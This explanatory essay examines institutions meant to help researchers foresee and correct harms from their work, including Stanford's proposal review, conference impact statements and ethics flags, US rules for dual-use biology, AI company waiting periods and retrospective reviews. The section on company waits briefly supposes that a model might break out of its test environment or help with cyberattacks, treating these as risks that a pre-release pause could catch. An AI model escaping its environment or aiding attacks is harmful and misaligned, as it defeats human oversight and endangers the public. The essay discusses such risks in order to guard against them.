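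**Severe and irreversible harms deserve the most scrutiny.** Thomas Douglas imagines a study with a 50 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. The benefit is ten times as likely as the harm, but the study would cause an average net loss of 2,500 lives (0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000). If the chance of an attack were 2 percent, the study would save 500 lives on average. The decision therefore depends on a small probability that experts may disagree about enormously, as they did over bird flu. A researcher with one day to consider consequences should usually spend most of it on whether such a harm is possible and what would prevent it.

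Researchers who concentrate on catastrophes have less time for more common harms and can miss them, as OpenAI missed medical spam. It is also easy to imagine a disaster that might follow from useful work. A reasonable safeguard is to require a plausible series of steps from the result to the harm and to ask someone with the relevant expertise to check it. This will sometimes let through a real danger that nobody can yet explain.

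**A researcher should write down the reasons for the decision and what would change it.** For example, they might estimate a 70 percent chance that at least three companies will adopt a method within two years, and name a kind of misuse that would lead them to stop releasing new versions. Anyone can check these notes later, and having them makes it harder for the researcher to remember the decision as wiser than it was or to keep finding new reasons to continue.

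The note takes an hour or two to write, and most of its long-run predictions can't be checked in time for its author to learn from them. It can also be uncomfortable to have, because it is evidence of recklessness if a researcher recorded a danger as an unreasonable risk and did nothing, while a researcher who never thought about the danger may be negligent. Some people will respond by writing as little as possible, especially if they expect a lawyer or a journalist to read it.

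## Which institutions help researchers look ahead and correct mistakes?

A researcher's written prediction is most useful if somebody asks for it before the work begins and checks it years later, perhaps after the researcher has retired. Individuals rarely do either without an institution's support. The table lists several ways universities, conferences, governments and companies have tried to help, ordered by when each applies.

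| When it acts | What people do | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Review grant proposals for risks to society | One year at one university, with no comparison group |
| During the work | Place social scientists in laboratories | About 20 short studies, mostly reported by the people who ran them |
| At publication | Require impact statements or checklists, and flag ethical problems | Several studies of what authors wrote, and one of what they changed |
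| Across a field | Restrict and review dual-use biology | In use since 2012, with few published results |
| Before using or releasing an AI model | Wait for a fixed period | Only just begun |
| After the work | Score forecasts, collect incidents and review old research | In use, but rarely linked to harm from particular research |

### Before the work: Stanford's review of proposals

American universities have ethics boards, called institutional review boards, to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much AI research involves no human participants, so many boards don't review it.

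In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review they created at Stanford. Researchers who apply to a large AI funding program there write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also have to explain how the project's design will reduce those risks. The organizers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

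The funding program first chooses the proposals it wants to support. At least two academics then read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different field. They can approve it, ask the researchers to respond or, as a last resort, recommend against funding it. The program makes the final decision but releases no money until the review is over.

The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It asked the teams behind all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. In 26 of the small projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. One team planned a sensor to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper, hoping other developers would copy those protections.

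In a survey covering 23 of the small projects, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced their design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a specific change they had made, though one had reorganized a whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected some influence later. Another might have acted on the panel's advice but had already collected the data, which is a good reason to hold the review early.

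These results are encouraging but weak. Nobody measured the researchers' habits beforehand, there was no comparison group, and a few people had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The burden on researchers was fairly light. One team spent about two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology, and everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, although some only if they had to.

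A medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". It probably couldn't have, because a panel from several fields has no special ability to predict when effects will arrive or whether the good ones will be larger. Such a panel can add to the list of possible effects, and at the 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria it might have included an immunologist, which the meeting lacked.

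Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) note in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that large public funders in the United States and Europe ask applicants about the impact of their research, but mostly about its public benefit. Applicants competing for money have little reason to volunteer possible harms.

### During the work: a social scientist in the laboratory

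Researchers make many important choices after they receive a grant. In the 2000s Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, joined an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado to see whether regular conversations could influence those choices. He later led a program at Arizona State University in which ten doctoral students each spent about 12 weeks in two laboratories.

The visitor asks about a decision the researcher is making that week, such as which chemical to use. The two discuss what the researcher wants to achieve, what else matters, what the alternatives are and what each might lead to. Fisher and his colleagues reported mostly practical changes, including safer ways to handle or dispose of materials and new ideas for making nanoparticles.

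This approach can address Collingridge's concern by catching problems while they are still easy to fix. But the people who reported the changes had usually taken part in the conversations, so they had reason to look for success. Each study also took months of someone's time, so a university could do this for a few risky projects but not for every AI paper.

Fisher's work belongs to a movement called responsible innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten wrote its best-known account, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They want researchers to explore several plausible futures without trying to predict which one will happen. If Joseph Weizenbaum had also imagined a future in which everybody could afford speech recognition, he might have thought of captions and of private individuals spying on each other. He wouldn't have needed to know how likely that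 future was.

Looking ahead achieves little unless someone can act on what is learned. Stilgoe and his colleagues describe a British project that planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometer high. The water was harmless, but the test was a step toward cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The funder required an independent panel to approve the test first. In 2011 the panel asked for more work on possible future uses and on public opinion, so the funder postponed the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

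Nobody can score a list of possible futures for accuracy, as they can a set of probability forecasts, because no outcome would prove the list wrong. People who make such lists may therefore not get better at it. Researchers can partly fix this by also forecasting the early signs of each future, such as the price of the technology in three years.

### At publication: what did impact statements achieve?

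In 2020 NeurIPS became the first leading AI conference to require an impact statement in every paper. Its brief instructions required authors to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society. The statement did not count toward the page limit.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) covers a sample of 300 such statements. Researchers wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, bias and other subjects, but some were more specific or more certain than others. An earlier survey of 50 researchers found that many considered the statement a burden and that most spent less than two hours on it.

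Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements so that others could study them, and concluded that a requirement to write them needs clearer guidance and better incentives. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), summarizing this and related research in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, report that authors often opted out or wrote very little, and that those who wrote more tended to emphasize benefits. They may have worried that reviewers would penalize them for describing the risks honestly.

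The conference did enforce some ethical limits. According to Prunkl and colleagues, it sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020 and rejected four. It had received more than 9,000 submissions, and reviewers could have spotted problems in those 13 without an impact statement.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors now state whether their paper discusses possible good and bad effects on society, or explain why the question does not apply. ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement but lets authors use a stock sentence if they think no consequence needs special mention. At ICLR, also a leading conference, authors can add an ethics statement, and reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review.

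These rules take each author little time, but thousands of people have to follow them. If 20,000 teams spend an hour each, that adds up to about ten working years. Nobody has shown that the statements prevented any harm, although some authors may have changed a project in ways that readers of the final paper couldn't see.

### Should foundational research be exempt?

The 2020 NeurIPS guidance allowed researchers to write that their theoretical work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The NeurIPS checklist still makes a similar allowance. For example, researchers who build a better image generator should mention that it could be used to make fake pictures, but those who develop a general method for training neural networks do not have to mention that it could help somebody build such a generator faster.

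Backpropagation is a general method for training neural networks, so this guidance would have let Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams skip the question in their 1986 paper, even though few AI papers have had larger effects.

The exemption is still partly reasonable, because the three authors could not have written anything specific and true about chatbots, and requiring every theorist to speculate would produce a lot of worthless text. But a researcher who marks a box "not applicable" does not distinguish between work that will have no consequences and work whose consequences can't be foreseen. Foundational work often takes the longest to have effects, so the exemption removes the question from the papers whose authors are least likely to be around when those effects appear. Some general methods also spread quickly, as FlashAttention did.

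On a better form, authors could answer that they cannot foresee the effects of their work, and would then name a development that should prompt someone to reassess them. In 1986, a good answer would have been "computers thousands of times faster". Such an answer takes one sentence and requires no prediction about society. But someone other than the author would have to keep the answers and check them, and no leading conference does this.

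### Do ethics flags change the research?

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether objections at publication affect what researchers do next. The study used the machine learning conference ICLR because it publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. From 2022 to 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review, 1,857 of which were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of the rejected or withdrawn papers and compared each with the original submission.

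In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 percent. Some of these teams removed information that could identify people, obtained participants' consent or added safety tests.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the authors could reasonably hope that the next conference's reviewers would not notice it. One author, who had rewritten the introduction but left the methods almost unchanged, compared peer review to a coin flip. The NeurIPS experiments with two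 committees suggest that this comparison only slightly exaggerates the role of chance.

The 17 percent figure could understate or overstate the flags' effect. It leaves out teams that abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the largest effect. But some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway, and there was no comparison with unflagged papers. Some flags were also probably mistaken, and teams would have been right to ignore those.

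Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider the concern. They also suggest an ethics review before researchers submit the full paper, when they can still change the experiments. Neither idea has been tried. The first could let one careless reviewer's objection follow a paper from conference to conference, although the new reviewer could dismiss it.

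### Across a field: American rules for dual-use biology

Biology has had compulsory review for longer. In March 2012, during the argument over the bird flu papers, the US government introduced a policy on the dual-use research it funds. According to HHS, the US health department, the policy covered 15 dangerous microbes and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A second policy in 2014 required universities to look for such research themselves, since they know their own laboratories best. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* explains how the two policies fitted together. Later in 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when HHS set up a committee to review proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus.

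These systems examined very few cases. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the national advisory board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. Some people took this as a sign that dangerous research was rare, and others thought the system was missing it. Nobody could tell who was right, because journals did not count the papers they had changed or rejected over concerns about dangerous research.

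The 2017 committee also handled few proposals. Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted three in about five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The committee approved two of them with changes, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. Both had first passed scientific review in 2013. Critics in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argue that the committee should have reviewed American-funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan but never did.

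Review could be very slow for the few teams it affected. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a team that applied in February 2022 to study mutations in the Covid-19 virus. The researchers spent hundreds of hours on paperwork, with no template to follow. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Two other virologists told Undark that the 2014 pause had held up their work on seasonal or low-risk flu viruses, and a third had cut back her work with dangerous pathogens.

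An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to do much better. Suppose 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. They would flag 8 dangerous projects and about 500 safe ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous. A narrower rule would avoid flagging most of those safe projects but would probably miss some of the 8 dangerous ones.

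The US government has moved back and forth between these errors. In May 2024 it announced broader rules for risky pathogen research, due to take effect a year later. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier proposal. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had judged that policy, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

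The order stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The American Society for Microbiology protested that some of the tuberculosis experiments had been standard practice for more than 40 years. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so stopping most of the tuberculosis projects was probably a mistake.

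The replacement came more than ten months late. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban covers creating mirror organisms. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might qualify. If it might, a university committee assesses the risks and a single national body decides whether to recommend funding, normally within 90 days. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

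Two parts of the policy deal with poor foresight. Researchers who unexpectedly produce a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The Australian mousepox team would have had to do this under such a rule. Reviewing the team's proposal might not have helped, because the policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and the team had judged a lethal virus unlikely. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared no risk. If it publishes the results, people will finally have some evidence about how much dangerous work goes unreported.

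The policy set deadlines of October 18 (90 days) for creating the national body and November 17 (120 days) for agencies to issue guidance, though another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused projects would stay paused until both the body and the guidance were in place. Even Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the new rules could be too permissive, too restrictive or somewhere in between, depending on how officials apply them (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

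Outsiders still can't judge whether the earlier reviews worked. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS tells other federal officials about its riskier projects and the precautions it takes, but does not share this information more widely. The rules have also changed too often for a fair test. A biologist who started a doctorate in 2012 has seen five federal policies, and the effects of their first paper may not have appeared yet.

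### How much time do company waiting periods buy?

Companies that develop AI mostly decide for themselves when to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

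In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not agreed to stop.

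A short delay can still be useful if the company learns something from it. Two weeks may be long enough to find that a model breaks out of its test environment or helps with cyberattacks, but it is much too short to learn anything about effects on jobs or politics. A company that waits alone also loses time while its competitors catch up, so it will be tempted to shorten the wait when competition is fiercest. Outsiders can judge the experiment only if Anthropic reports what it found during each wait and whether it changed its plans.

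### After the work: who checks?

Some organizations score their old forecasts. In 2022, Open Philanthropy reported that 743 of its staff's predictions about grants had an average Brier score of about 0.22, only slightly better than answering 50 percent every time. Staff who see such results can adjust, but most of these predictions were about what a grant would achieve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel can run much longer than a single project, although its questions are about AI in general and not particular papers.

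Incident monitoring does not depend on forecasts. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. They have sent in more than two million reports, which can show investigators a pattern before it causes a crash. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects accounts of harm mainly from the news, so it can miss problems that no journalist heard about. An entry usually names a product and a company, so the researchers whose work led to the product may never learn that their research played a part in the harm.

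Governments have also paid for reviews of old research, as the Pentagon did with Project Hindsight. The largest recent example is Britain's 2014 national assessment, for which universities submitted 6,975 case studies of how research published since 1993 had affected the world outside universities. RAND Europe estimated that preparing them cost about £55 million. The assessment helped determine each university's funding, which gave researchers a strong reason to trace the effects of their work. But universities chose their own cases and earned money only for benefits, so they had no reason to submit research that had done harm.

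A more informative review would randomly sample grants from 10, 20 and 30 years ago and record whether each had good effects, bad effects, both or neither. That would give researchers a base rate for these outcomes, which neither Hindsight nor the British assessment can provide. Reviewers would still have to guess what would have happened without each grant.

Such reviews need an organization that lasts longer than a career, and few are safe from cuts or dismissals for that long. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology, then closed it in 1995 to save money. In 2014 the government dismissed the longest-serving members of its biosecurity advisory board by email. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has had more success. Over about ten years it made and tracked 58 recommendations on the safety of pathogen research, and agencies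 had carried out 49 of them by December 2025. This shows that an outside body can get officials to act, though not that each recommendation was right.

### Could anyone test these properly?

NeurIPS has shown how to test peer review fairly, by sending the same papers to two separate committees. A funder could similarly test ethics review by choosing at random which proposals go through it, then comparing the reviewed and unreviewed projects a few years later.

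The main difficulty in testing whether review works is the number of projects needed. Suppose 10 percent of unreviewed projects lead to some misuse within five years, and review halves this to 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a funder would need about 430 projects in each group, roughly ten times as many as Stanford reviewed in its first year. If review halved the risk of a rarer harm, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the funder would need about 47,000 projects in each group.

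A large funder or conference could therefore test whether review reduces common, early problems, but no realistic trial could show whether it prevents rare disasters. People have to judge that by indirect evidence, such as whether reviewers catch dangerous proposals planted as a test.
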